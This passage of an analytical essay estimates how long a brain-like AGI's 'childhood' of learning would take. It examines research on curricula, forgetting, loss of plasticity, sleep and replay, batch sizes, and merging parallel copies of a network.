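Nobody has measured how long the longest chain in a human upbringing is, and Byrnes says he has no good sense of it. School mathematics gives a rough idea. A pupil who studies it for an hour a day, 180 days a year, for 13 years spends 2,340 hours going from counting to the end of school. But a five-year-old who starts to count already understands speech and knows that objects stay put. If we add every waking hour of the first five years, the chain comes to about 23,000 hours, a fifth of the 117,000 waking hours before age 20. At k = 100, the chain would take just under ten days.

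This estimate probably counts too much of early childhood, because a toddler can practice walking and talking in the same week without either depending much on the other. It may also be based on the wrong chain of learning. Learning to judge people could take longer than learning mathematics, since a teenager who misreads a friend may need months to find out. People can also gain the same knowledge in different ways. Kelli, who was blind, still worked out what looking was.

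### Whether networks need an order

The best-known evidence that order matters when training an artificial network comes from *Learning and development in neural networks* (Elman, 1993). Elman trained a small network to predict the next word in sentences from an invented language. Many of the sentences were complex, with one clause inside another, such as "boys who chase dogs see girls". When the network was trained on the full language from the start, it failed to learn even the sentences it had practiced on. It succeeded when Elman divided the training into five stages of 10,000 sentences. The first stage had only simple sentences, and each later stage replaced another 2,500 of them with complex ones.

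The network also learned the full language when Elman limited its memory at first. He erased its record of earlier words after every three or four words, then gradually extended its memory. He suggested that children's limited memory might help them learn language too, although he acknowledged that networks learn some other problems best when trained on everything at once.

Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, tried to repeat Elman's result with a similar network and more realistic languages, in which, for example, only people could walk dogs. Across 240 runs, starting with simple sentences didn't improve results in any condition, and in most it made them worse. The networks learned simple patterns before complex ones even when the sentences were mixed together. Rohde and Plaut had also changed several settings, including using much larger starting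 weights (the initial strengths of the connections), so Elman's network may have failed because of its settings rather than the order of the sentences.

A curriculum is an ordering of training data from easy to hard. Wu (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, tested thousands of orderings, including hardest first and random. On standard datasets, random order did as well as the others or better. Easy-to-hard order helped when training time was short or the data contained errors. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* reports that 13 teams in the BabyLM competition tried a curriculum and most got no consistent improvement.

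More recent results are somewhat better. Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Random Sampling*, trained more than 200 language models and found that good curricula matched the performance of random order in 18% to 45% fewer steps, a speedup of about 1.2 to 1.8 times. When they sorted a fixed set of 10 billion tokens strictly from easy to hard, most of the advantage came in the first 4 billion. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) reports gains of up to 12 percentage points over random order from ranking examples by their measured influence on training. But Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, found that models went through the same phases of learning in every order tested, and that curricula steadied the training of small models much more than that of larger ones.

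The order of lessons would still matter for a brain-like learner. A language model may be trained on text about cohomology before it can multiply, but its trillions of training tokens will include many more passages on both. A learner with only as much experience as a child would waste much of it on lessons it could not yet follow if they came in an arbitrary order.

### What early training leaves behind

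Early experience can also do lasting harm to a network. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) trained an image-recognition network on blurred pictures, to imitate a cataract. They then trained it on clear pictures for 160 more passes through the whole set. If the blur had lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the network did not catch up with one trained only on clear pictures, and in the worst cases it made three times as many errors.

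Networks that began with upside-down pictures recovered fully. Pure noise did less harm than blur, apparently because networks learned nothing about pictures from noise but learned from blur that pictures have no fine detail.

The network had no inhibitory cells or mesh-like structures to close its critical period, so Achille and colleagues suggest that such periods may come from how learning systems process information and not only from biochemistry. If so, developers would have to get a machine's first months right, because more training later might not undo early harm.

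Training on early data can make a network perform worse later, even when the data are good. When new data arrive, engineers would like to continue training the network they already have, which they call a warm start. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained one network on half of a set of photographs and then on all of them, and a second network on all of them from the beginning. Both learned their training photographs equally well. On photographs they had not seen, the warm-started network was right 74.4% of the time and the fresh one 78.0%.

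A few passes through the first half were enough to cause some damage. Ash and Adams found settings that closed the gap, but with those settings the warm-started network took about as long to train as a new one. A simple trick worked better. Before each round of new data, they shrank every weight toward zero and added a little random noise:

**new weight = λ × old weight + noise, where λ is between 0 and 1**

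This method, called "shrink and perturb", keeps most of what the network has learned but makes the network easier to change. A method like this would matter a great deal to a lifelong learner, which gets new data every day and can't start over each time.

### Forgetting, and losing the ability to learn

A neural network that learns one thing after another tends to overwrite what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other numbers and then taught it to add two. After a little training on adding two, it could no longer add one.

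*DYNA* (2026) describes the usual remedies. Engineers can penalize changes to the weights that matter most for old tasks, mix old examples with the new ones, or leave the network unchanged and store new facts outside it. Mixing in old examples takes time. If a learner reviewed one old hour for every new one, at the same speed, its 117,000 hours would take 98 days at k = 100 instead of 49. External storage avoids the review, but it suits facts better than skills such as riding a bicycle, which take more than looking up instructions.

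A network can also lose its ability to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues demonstrated this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) by giving networks thousands of small tasks in a row. Each task was to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats from houses. The network went through 1,200 training pictures 250 times, took a test on 200 new pictures of the same two kinds, and moved on to another pair. The tasks did not get harder on average, and the tests did not cover earlier tasks, so a falling score could only mean that the network was learning less well. It got up to 88% right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th it did about as well as a simple linear network or worse.

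In another experiment, a network learned to recognize five kinds of object, then ten, and so on up to 100. Dohare and colleagues kept training it on the old kinds so that forgetting would not affect the result. Up to 40 kinds, its earlier training helped it do better than a network trained from scratch on the same pictures. After that it fell behind, and at 100 kinds its accuracy was 5% lower.

The most worrying result for a lifelong learner came from a simulated robot ant learning to walk. With a standard algorithm, the ant improved for about 3 million time steps and then got worse. By 20 million steps it failed on every attempt, although the ground had not changed. The network's weights had kept growing, and most of its units had stopped responding to any input.

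Dohare and colleagues fixed this with a method called continual backpropagation. It scores each unit by how strongly it responds and how much the next layer depends on it, and every so often gives the lowest-scoring unit new random input connections. It also sets that unit's output connections to zero, so the change doesn't disturb what the network already does, and protects the unit from being replaced again until it has had time to become useful. In one layer of 512 units, the method replaced one unit about every 200 updates. That was enough to remove the loss of plasticity in the picture experiments, and the method kept the ant improving for all 50 million steps. Penalizing large weights also helped in many cases, but Adam, dropout and normalization, three of the most common techniques in deep learning, made the problem worse.

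The remedy doesn't prevent forgetting, and the networks were tiny compared with a brain. But people keep learning for decades, so the brain must have some way of staying plastic, and a faithful copy of its algorithm would have it too. If an inaccurate copy learned well for ten subjective years and then stopped, its developers would need more than a month at k = 100 to discover the fault, and just as long to test each repair on a new learner.

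### Continual learning in 2025 and 2026

Today's language models mostly avoid these problems because companies stop changing the weights before release. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, a March 2026 paper by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik, criticizes this arrangement. Engineers have to collect new data and rebuild a model when conditions change, as The Indian Express explains in *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*. The paper proposes a controller that would decide when a system should learn by watching and when by acting.

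AI researchers disagree about how hard it will be to make models learn continually. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Patel and Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, see the lack of continual learning as a major obstacle to general intelligence. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said his company had some evidence that the problem was easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

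One of the strongest results so far is on learning new facts. In October 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues gave a language model a large table of memory slots, only a few of which it used for any one piece of text. To teach it a new fact, they changed only the slots it used much more for that fact than for ordinary text. The model learned the facts as well as it did with ordinary retraining, but its score on a separate set of general-knowledge questions fell by 11% instead of 89%.

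How a model practices also affects how much it forgets. Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal found in 2025 that models learning a new task by trial and error forgot less than models imitating worked examples, even when both learned it equally well. Their explanation is that a model practicing on its own attempts tends to find a solution close to what it already does.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) compares several methods on models given new subjects or facts that change over time. Methods that put new information in the model's instructions adapted quickly at each stage but did worse on later tasks. Compressing old information reduced computation but did little to help the model learn new tasks. The paper concludes that different kinds of change call for different kinds of update, so continual learning is not a single ability.

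An 11% loss is much better than 89%, but it would still add up over thousands of rounds of learning. These experiments also cover a limited number of facts or tasks, and none shows a model building one skill on another for years, as a child does. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI would have to learn continually from the start, because a person who couldn't would have complete amnesia for new events. If he is right, the weaknesses of language models are weak evidence of how well such a system would learn. They do suggest that its developers would have few existing solutions to use.

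### A fast store and a slow store

In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed an explanation of how the brain avoids catastrophic forgetting. In their theory of complementary learning systems, the hippocampus stores a new event quickly and keeps it separate from other memories. Most of the cortex learns slowly, making small changes over many examples, which lets it find patterns that hold across them. The hippocampus then replays its stored events to the cortex, mixed in with older ones, so the cortex can learn the new events without losing earlier knowledge.

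They illustrated this with a network that had learned facts about plants and animals, such as that a robin can fly. When they trained it on penguins alone, it quickly learned that penguins swim and don't fly, but it became less accurate about other animals. When they mixed penguins in with the other examples, it learned about them more slowly but retained what it had learned before. The theory also explains why people with damage to the hippocampus often lose recent memories but keep old ones, which the cortex has already had time to learn.

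Byrnes doubts that memories move out of the hippocampus. He thinks they stay there, and that the rest of the cortex needs several exposures to most things before it changes. The cortex needs repetition on either account.

Replay can run much faster than the original experience. Albert Lee and Matthew Wilson recorded from the hippocampus of rats as they ran along a track and then slept. During deep sleep, the cells fired in the same order as on the track, about 20 times faster. David Euston, Masami Tatsuno and McNaughton found replay at six to seven times the original speed in the prefrontal cortex. But in dreaming sleep, Wilson and Kenway Louie found sequences that ran at roughly the original speed.

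Fast replay comes in short bursts. If a burst lasted a tenth of a second and one came every second, eight hours of sleep would contain 48 minutes of replay. At 20 times the original speed, that would be enough to replay a 16-hour day once. Real bursts are usually less frequent, and many contain no recognizable replay, so the brain probably replays only part of each day. The bursts do seem to help with learning. Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues interrupted them with small electrical pulses while rats slept after training in a maze, and those rats learned the maze more slowly than rats that received pulses at other moments.

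Consolidation, the process by which new memories become stable and join older knowledge, is faster when the learner already has related knowledge. Dorothy Tse and colleagues showed this in 2007 by teaching rats which flavor of food went with which place in an arena. The rats took weeks to learn the first six pairs, but then learned two new pairs in a single trial each. When the researchers destroyed the hippocampus two days later, the rats still remembered the new pairs, although rat memories usually depend on the hippocampus for weeks. Rats that lost the hippocampus three hours after learning did not remember the new pairs.

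If the same holds for a brain-like machine, it would learn slowest at first and faster later, as long as the new lessons fitted what it had already learned. In 2013 McClelland found the same pattern in his network, which could quickly learn about a new bird that resembled familiar ones without disrupting its earlier learning. Lessons that contradicted earlier ones still had to be mixed in slowly with old ones.

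### Chemistry or algorithm

People remember more when they spread their study over several days than when they do it all at once. Many also seem to benefit from sleeping between sessions. Matthew Walker and colleagues taught people to tap a short sequence of keys and found that they were about 20% faster after a night's sleep, but hardly any faster after the same number of hours awake. Timothy Rickard and colleagues later argued that much of this gain is recovery from tiredness built up during practice.

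Delays like these could greatly lengthen a chain of lessons. If each of the 20 chained lessons in the imaginary course required a night's sleep after the previous one, the chain would take about 20 subjective days instead of 20 hours. At k = 100, that is nearly five hours instead of 12 minutes. Extra learners would not shorten the chain, because the nights would still have to come one after another.

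Some of the delay is chemical, because lasting memories require cells to make new proteins, which takes hours. Fruit flies form long-lasting memories of a smell after ten training sessions with 15-minute rests between them, but not after ten sessions without rests. Mario Pagani and colleagues showed in 2009 that changing the activity of a single enzyme changed how long the rests had to be. A computer can store a number permanently in a fraction of a second, so it doesn't have this delay.

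The need to mix new material with old seems to be part of the algorithm, because artificial networks have no proteins and still forget without it. Results from Tse's rats also suggest that chemistry alone doesn't set the pace of consolidation, since the new pairs stopped depending on the hippocampus sooner than other memories do.

Sleep may have a second function that a machine would also need. Giulio Tononi and Chiara Cirelli propose that learning strengthens connections during the day and that sleep weakens them again, which keeps the brain from running out of room to learn. In mice, they and their colleagues found that the contact areas of connections were about 18% smaller after sleep than after waking. Similarly, Ash and Adams, and also Dohare and colleagues, found that shrinking the weights of artificial networks helped keep them able to learn.

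A machine might not have to sleep to do either job. DQN, DeepMind's Atari-playing program, stored its recent experience and trained on random samples of it while it kept playing. The penalty on large weights in the ant experiment also worked during ordinary training. An animal may have to do this work offline because the same cells can't replay an earlier walk while they are guiding the current one, but developers could run the replay on separate chips.

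If they couldn't separate the two, and the machine had to sleep eight hours in 24 as a person does, its 20 years would take 73 days at k = 100 instead of 49. If replay is the only reason for those hours, a machine could also shorten them by replaying continuously instead of in bursts. On the figures above, replaying a 16-hour day once at 20 times its original speed would take 48 subjective minutes, which over the 20 years would add about two and a half days to the 49.

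## Dividing experience among parallel copies

Developers could copy a machine partway through its training and give each copy different experiences. In the comments on *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, Byrnes imagines a machine with the mind of an eight-year-old, whose makers understand how it learns but can't interpret what it has learned. They make ten identical copies. For the next hour, one copy reads a book about trucks, another watches a television show about baking, a third builds a sandcastle in virtual reality, and the other seven each do something different. Byrnes asks whether the makers can then combine everything the copies learned into one mind that is no worse than if it had done all ten things in sequence.

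If they can, the machine gets ten hours of childhood in one, without a faster chip.

Byrnes was responding to a reader who thought the speed of a single learner hardly mattered, because developers would run many at once. The reader's example was AlphaZero, which trained in a few hours with hundreds or thousands of copies, each playing at an unremarkable pace. Byrnes asked whether copies could learn separately and then merge. He guessed that a machine-learning engineer would say obviously yes, since the field has always worked this way, and that a biologist would say no, because brains did not evolve to merge. His own view was in between: he was cautiously optimistic as long as the copies' activities were different enough and they merged and split again often. His essay had assumed the biologist's answer, as the worst case.

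The reader replied that the argument made by Byrnes's imaginary biologist was circular. Animals can't split, merge or store exact recordings of their experience, so they would have to learn in a single stream even if their learning algorithm allowed something better. Evolution might have settled on an algorithm that works only in sequence, but the reader considered this pure speculation. Byrnes said he didn't agree with the biologist either. He accepted that parallel copies would be useful, but didn't know whether they would cut 30 years of experience to 15, 5 or 2.

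The reader is right that animals provide no evidence against merging. But AlphaZero provides little evidence that merging would work for a brain-like learner, which would have to manage with far less experience than the millions of games AlphaZero needed. Another comment on the essay noted that the brain learns quickly from one experience at a time, and that nobody knows how.

### Pooling every change

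The engineer's confidence comes mainly from a method called data parallelism. A network learns by changing the strengths of its connections. For each example, the training program calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and relative size of the change to each connection that would reduce the network's error. Engineers put identical copies of the network on many chips and give each copy different examples. The chips average the copies' gradients and use the result to make the same change to every copy, so the copies stay identical. The examples that contribute to one change are called a batch.

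Averaging helps because one example is a poor guide to how the network should change. A photograph of a cat on a sofa might push the network toward treating sofas as a sign of cats, but these errors mostly cancel out over a thousand photographs. Once the average is nearly accurate, another thousand photographs hardly improve it.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, found a formula for this trade-off:

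**(S/Smin − 1) × (E/Emin − 1) = 1**

S is the number of sequential updates the network needs to reach a chosen level of skill, and E is the number of examples it uses. Smin and Emin are their lowest possible values, and the critical batch size is Emin/Smin. This S is different from the S in T = W + S/k, which is the learner's remaining serial experience.

Suppose a task needs at least 1,000 updates and at least a million examples. The critical batch size is then 1,000, and the formula gives these results:

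| Batch size | Sequential updates | Examples used |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 101,000 | 1.01 million |
| 100 | 11,000 | 1.1 million |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 million |
| 10,000 | 1,100 | 11 million |
| 100,000 | 1,010 | 101 million |

Increasing the batch size from 10 examples to 100 removes almost nine-tenths of the updates and requires only slightly more examples in total. At the critical batch size, the network needs twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum number of examples. Increasing the batch size from 10,000 to 100,000 requires about nine times as many examples and saves only 90 updates.

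McCandlish and colleagues found critical batch sizes from 20, for a network that compressed and rebuilt pictures of house numbers, to more than 10 million, for the team video game Dota 2. Harder tasks generally allowed larger batches, and the critical size typically grew tenfold or more during training. The reader of Byrnes's essay therefore argued that an AGI, which would have to learn many hard tasks, could use almost any amount of parallel hardware. He cited a 2021 experiment by Jonas Geiping and colleagues, who trained an image-recognition network on its whole dataset at every update. The network needed 39 times fewer updates (3,000 instead of 117,000) but about ten times as many passes through the pictures.

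### What later measurements changed

McCandlish and colleagues predicted the critical batch size from how much gradients vary between examples. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured it directly. They took partly trained language models, continued training each one at several batch sizes for two billion tokens, and looked for the largest batch that did no harm. The older method had underestimated the critical size by several orders of magnitude. The critical size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and leveled off at around 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. Merrill and colleagues then trained a model to a slightly better result with 43% fewer updates by starting with a small batch size and doubling it twice.

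If a brain-like learner followed the same pattern, parallel copies would help it least as an infant, so Byrnes's choice of an eight-year-old would be a favorable case for using them.

Rearranging the formula gives E = Emin + B × Smin, where B is the batch size, so larger batches should always need more examples. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, found that this prediction fails under a training schedule many AI companies now use, in which the size of the changes stays constant for most of the run. Larger batches used more data to reach an easy target but less to reach a hard one. Each target also had a minimum batch size, below which the network could not reach it. These results favor large batches more than the 2018 formula does, at least late in training.

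The critical size grows with the amount of training data but hardly at all with the size of the network, as *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) and *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) both report. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives a version of this rule, fitted by Hanlin Zhang and colleagues:

**critical batch size in tokens = 22.91 × (training tokens)^0.47**

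For 15 trillion tokens, the amount used for Llama 3, the rule gives about 36 million tokens per batch. For 100 million tokens, close to the number of words a child hears, it gives about 132,000. At that batch size, a network could process a childhood's worth of words in about 760 updates, each pooling roughly 11 days of speech. This applies the rule to less data than researchers usually test it on. The BabyLM models also learned little about the world from that many words, so the estimate doesn't show that a child's learning could happen in 760 steps.

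Trial-and-error learning has a limit too. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that doubling the batch roughly halved the number of updates a language model needed, but that this pattern broke down in the largest batches (2,048 and 4,096 prompts, with eight attempts at each). The limit can also differ between skills in one network. In *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026), a network that predicted what people would do next online had a critical batch size of about 570 for general prediction, but only a third of that for ranking the most likely items first. A brain-like learner might similarly be able to divide its study of geography among many copies, but its study of friendship among only a few.

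### Fifteen years, five or two

The 2018 formula also gives S = Smin + Emin/B. Byrnes's question about the 30 years has roughly the same form:

**years each copy lives = years that must be serial + (years that copies can share ÷ number of copies)**

This is an analogy, because the formula assumes that examples are random samples, and the hours of a childhood are not. But it shows what each of his figures would require.

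| Years each copy lives, instead of 30 | Most that could be serial, with 10 copies | Most that could be serial, with 100 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 13.3 years | 14.8 years |
| 5 | 2.2 years | 4.7 years |
| 2 | impossible | 1.7 years |

Parallel copies could halve the 30 years even if almost half of the experience had to be serial. Cutting the time to two years would require that nearly all experience after infancy could happen in any order.

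The chain of lessons from infancy to the end of school mathematics falls between these cases. It takes up roughly 23,000 of the 117,000 waking hours before age 20. If ten copies could share all the other hours, each would live through about 32,400 hours. At k = 100 that would take 13.5 days, compared with 49 days for a single copy. A hundred copies would take ten days, so the extra 90 copies would save less than four days.

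The ten copies would live through 324,000 hours between them, so the run would need almost three times as much computing as raising a single learner. But delays between chips would be much easier to manage, because each copy would run on fewer chips. On Greenblatt's estimate of the brain's computation, ten copies at k = 100 would need about 750 H100s, or 75 each. A single learner that lived through the full 10⁹ seconds in two weeks would have to be spread over 620.

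Parallel copies could help less if the learner is very sample-efficient. The critical batch size is Emin/Smin, so if a learner needs 1,000 times fewer examples than today's networks but just as many sequential updates, its critical batch size is 1,000 times smaller. A child who learns a word from hearing it once gains little from nine copies who hear it in the same hour. The copies would have to spend their time on different things, as they do in Byrnes's example.

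### What the brain's algorithm would have to allow

Nobody knows whether brains calculate anything like a gradient. As far as neuroscientists can tell, each connection changes according to the activity of the two cells it joins and chemical signals, such as dopamine, that reach many cells at once. Researchers call this a local learning rule. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* argues that every biologically plausible rule proposed since 1949 has at best roughly matched the performance of backpropagation, the standard way of calculating gradients. The reader of Byrnes's essay assumed that the brain's rule also estimates gradients, but noisily. If so, a program could record the change each copy's experience would make to a connection and average those changes across copies, as engineers do now.

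Averaging the copies' changes should work best for slow learning, in which each experience makes a small change. It would work badly for a system like the hippocampus, which stores an event after a single exposure. If one copy in ten sees a truck catch fire, averaging leaves the memory of the fire at a tenth of its strength. Adding the changes would preserve the memory, but it would make a lesson that all ten copies had learned ten times too strong. The makers would probably have to average the copies' slow-learning stores and keep all the fast-learning stores side by side.

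If ten copies were merged, the resulting machine would remember spending the same afternoon in ten different ways. People's memories form a single sequence, and a brain-like program might rely on that. Its makers could label each memory with the copy it came from, but the machine would still have to learn what the labels meant.

The copies would also have to send one another a lot of data. At k = 100, a subjective hour lasts 36 seconds. If each copy sent its full set of connection strengths once per subjective hour, and the set took up 100 gigabytes, as Byrnes guessed, each copy would send about 2.8 gigabytes per second. A modern data center can handle that. If the set took up 100 terabytes, the rate would be 2.8 terabytes per second for each copy, which is close to the speed at which an H100 reads its own memory. Merging once per subjective day would make both rates 24 times lower.

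Parallel copies don't all have to wait for one another. *Asynchronous methods for deep reinforcement learning* (2016) describes several players of the same video game that each send updates to a shared network whenever they have them. Because the players are usually in different parts of the game, their updates are less alike than successive updates from a single player. This variety served the same purpose as a store of past experience, so the researchers dropped the store. Parallel copies of a brain-like machine might likewise replace part of replay by mixing different kinds of new experience, but they would not bring back lessons from five years earlier.

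### Learning from other copies' recordings

Another approach shares the copies' experiences without combining their brains. The copies act in the world and record what they saw, what they did and how it turned out. One central learner then studies the recordings. DQN learned this way from its own past play, and in later systems hundreds of players added their recordings to one shared store.

This approach requires much less of the algorithm, because the central learner only has to learn from replayed experience, which the brain seems to do during sleep. But it may save no time, because replaying ten hours of recordings at the learner's usual speed would take ten hours. The learner could save time by skipping most recordings or by replaying them much faster, as sleeping rats do with their experiences.

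Skipping makes the most sense when learning involves many failed attempts. The reader of Byrnes's essay imagined someone outside a deadly maze, watching others run into its traps and wanting to see as many attempts as possible before going in. If 1,000 copies spend an hour looking for the way through and one finds it, the central learner can study that copy's route in a minute or two. It can't take the same shortcut with a copy practicing the violin, because the value comes from the hours of practice rather than from a discovery made in any one minute.

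The recordings also contain another copy's choices. A copy that split off an hour ago would have made nearly the same choices, so this is a smaller problem than it was for the kittens that rode in baskets. The problem grows as the copies diverge.

Copies could also teach one another by talking. Byrnes doubted that this would speed up a machine's early learning much, because a machine that still knows less than people do can learn from existing textbooks and lectures.

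### AlphaStar and OpenAI Five

DeepMind and OpenAI have shown how much experience parallel copies can gather. In January 2019, DeepMind reported that each AlphaStar agent had played up to 200 years of StarCraft II in 14 days, after first learning from recordings of human games. That is about 5,200 times real time. OpenAI's Dota 2 system, OpenAI Five, had played about 45,000 years of the game over ten months when it beat the world champions in April 2019. Tens of thousands of games ran at once, and each training batch contained more than a million moments of play.

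OpenAI ran its games at about half normal speed so that it could fit slightly more than twice as many on the same computers, which means none of this came from speeding up the games.

OpenAI Five needed parallel play largely because it learned slowly. If a professional has roughly 10,000 hours of experience, the program played almost 40,000 times as much. Playing 10,000 hours without a break would take a person about 14 months, not much longer than the ten months OpenAI took. A brain-like learner that needed only a professional's experience, and could divide it as freely as OpenAI Five did, would finish in minutes. But a learner that efficient might not be able to divide its experience so freely.

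Games are also unusually easy to divide among copies. A game of StarCraft II or Dota 2 usually ends within an hour, and the next one starts from the same position, so thousands of copies can start playing at the same time. Childhood doesn't restart this way, and a nine-year-old's friendships depend on what happened when she was eight. A copy can't gain the experience of a five-year friendship without living through all five years.

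DeepMind did not try to merge different players, either. Copies of one agent shared a single network, but different agents in its league had separate networks and learned by playing one another. DeepMind used several of these agents in its matches against professionals.

### Merging copies that have grown apart

Byrnes's ten copies run separately for an hour before being merged, so their connections change in different ways. The simplest way to merge them is to average each connection's strength across the copies.

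In 2016, Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google developed this idea as a way to train networks on people's phones without collecting their data. A server sends every phone the same network. Each phone trains it for a while on its own data and sends back the result. The server then averages the returned networks and sends out the new version. This method, called federated averaging, needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than averaging at every update.

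Merging separately trained copies by averaging their connection strengths depends on the copies having started with the same ones. McMahan and colleagues trained two networks on separate sets of handwritten digits. When both networks had started with the same random connection strengths, their average performed better than either network. When they had started with different ones, the average performed much worse than either. Two networks can do the same job with their units in a different order, so averaging them can mix the connections of units that do different things.

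Even copies that start out identical may become too different to average. In 2020, Jonathan Frankle and colleagues made two copies of an image-recognition network, trained them on the same pictures in different random orders, and then averaged their weights in various proportions. When they made the copies before any training, the averaged networks failed. When they first trained a small network for about 3% of its normal training, or a large one for about 20%, the averaged networks worked as well as the copies did. Early training seems to settle the general form of the solution, so that copies made afterward stay similar enough to be averaged.

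This is also encouraging for an eight-year-old, who would already have settled a great deal. But Frankle's copies saw the same pictures, while Byrnes's copies would have completely different experiences. In 2018, Yue Zhao and colleagues tested an extreme case in which each simulated phone had data from only one category. Accuracy fell by up to 55% compared with ordinary training. Giving every phone the same small sample of all the categories, equal to 5% of the data, recovered much of the loss. For Byrnes's copies, that might mean spending a few minutes of each hour on the same review material.

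The experiment closest to his question is DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023. Eight copies of a partly trained language model each made 500 updates independently on its own share of the text. The researchers averaged the eight sets of changes, applied the average to the shared model with some momentum from earlier rounds, and sent the new model back to all eight. They compared the results by perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better).

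| Training method | Updates in sequence | Text used | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 1× | 1× | 16.2 |
| Eight copies, averaged at every update | 1× | 8× | 15.3 |
| Eight copies, averaged every 500 updates | 1× | 8× | 15.0 |
| One copy, trained for eight times as long | 8× | 8× | 14.7 |

In an eighth of the time, eight copies got about 80% of the improvement that one copy got from the same experience in sequence. Sorting the text so that each copy had different subjects made little difference to the final result. So the answer to Byrnes's question, for this network and this task, is that the merged model is slightly worse than the serial one. But the copies never trained separately for more than 500 updates, and they were all learning the same skill, predicting text.

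Other researchers have merged networks that learned different skills. Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained copies of one image model on different tasks, such as recognizing cars or reading house numbers. They calculated how much training had changed each copy's connection strengths, then added the changes from all the copies to the original model. With two tasks, the combined model kept about 99% of the separately trained copies' accuracy on average. With eight, it kept about 91%.

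Some of that loss occurs because two skills require opposite changes to the same connection. In 2023, Prateek Yadav and colleagues reduced this loss by discarding the smallest changes, determining whether the remaining changes to each connection strengthened or weakened it overall, and averaging only those that agreed with that direction. They later found that larger and better-trained models are easier to merge. In 2025, the AI company Cohere used merging to build its Command A model, combining models trained separately in areas such as coding and mathematics.

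All of these specialists began with the same broad training and then learned separately for a short time, so the evidence supports splitting copies late and merging them often. Merging also requires the connections in one copy to match those in the others. Copies that used Dohare's continual backpropagation would stop matching because each would replace different units. The same would happen if copies grew and removed connections, as brains do throughout life.

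### Copying an adult

Copying becomes much simpler once the AI has matured, because its makers need only duplicate a file and run it on more computers. Even a 100-terabyte file would take about two hours to send at 12.5 gigabytes per second. By Greenblatt's estimate, the 620 H100s that trained one learner in two weeks could then run about 800 copies of it at human speed.

Copying one trained adult into 800 workers doesn't shorten the first childhood, because the adult has to be trained before it can be copied. Copying can save time when training goes wrong, though. Byrnes expects that developers could often rescue a partly trained model instead of starting again. If they kept a copy from each subjective year, they could go back to age 12 and try several different versions of the teenage years at once.

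Ilya Sutskever described a future of this kind in a November 2025 interview with Patel. He compared the system he has in mind to a gifted and eager 15-year-old who doesn't know much yet, and said it would learn particular jobs after its release. Patel said this could lead to instances of one model working throughout the economy, each learning a different job, with the model pooling what they all learned. The model could then have more skills than any person, even if nobody improved its learning algorithm.

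Parallel copies would be especially useful here, because faster chips can't speed up real jobs. If learning to work with people took six months of real-world practice, and ten copies could share it perfectly, W would fall from six months to about 18 days. The hard part would be pooling what the copies learned, because a copy that had spent a year as a nurse and one that had spent it as an accountant would have had far longer to diverge than the copies in any of these merging experiments. If they couldn't be merged, the company would still have a nurse and an accountant, and could train as many other specialists as it had computers to run.

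## Starting from pretrained components

Developers could try to skip part of a machine's childhood by giving it what another system has already learned. They could let it question a language model, connect it to a pretrained vision network, transfer a trained network's knowledge into its connections, or start it from a saved copy of an earlier brain-like agent.

All but the last of these have a compatibility problem. A trained network stores what it has learned as patterns of numbers that suit its own structure. A brain-like learner would have to read patterns it had not formed, build on them and correct their errors.

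### A language model as tutor

A tutor and a pupil exchange words, so neither needs access to the other's connections. The pupil can also check the tutor's answers elsewhere and reject the wrong ones.

In 2025, Gregory Kestin and colleagues published a trial in which 194 Harvard physics students each studied one topic with an AI tutor and another in a well-run class. They learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in a median of 49 minutes instead of 60. But they were skilled adult learners, and their teachers had written the worked answers that the tutor relied on. If a tutor halved the 15,000 hours a pupil spends in school, a machine at k = 100 would save about three days.

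A written tutor would do little for the machine in its infancy, when it can't yet read. Later, the machine could use it to look up facts instead of memorizing them. That would help less with understanding, because a learner that has never encountered fractions doesn't know what to ask about them.

### A ready-made visual system

A visual encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers describing what is in it. Developers could connect one to the learner and freeze it, leaving its connection strengths unchanged. The learner would then have to work out from experience what the numbers meant.

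Human brains can do something similar. A cochlear implant stimulates the hearing nerve through about 20 electrodes, replacing the input from roughly 3,500 sensory cells in the inner ear. Adults who went deaf after learning to speak often find the signal strange at first, but most can understand speech in a quiet room within a year. At k = 100, a year of experience would take less than four days. People born deaf who get their first implant as adults usually do much worse, so it may be safest to connect an encoder at the start.

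An encoder may also leave out something the learner needs. In 2022, Simone Parisi and colleagues found that simulated robots could learn from frozen encoders about as well as from the exact positions of objects. But the encoders' later layers had discarded detail needed for fine movements, so the researchers had to use earlier layers too.

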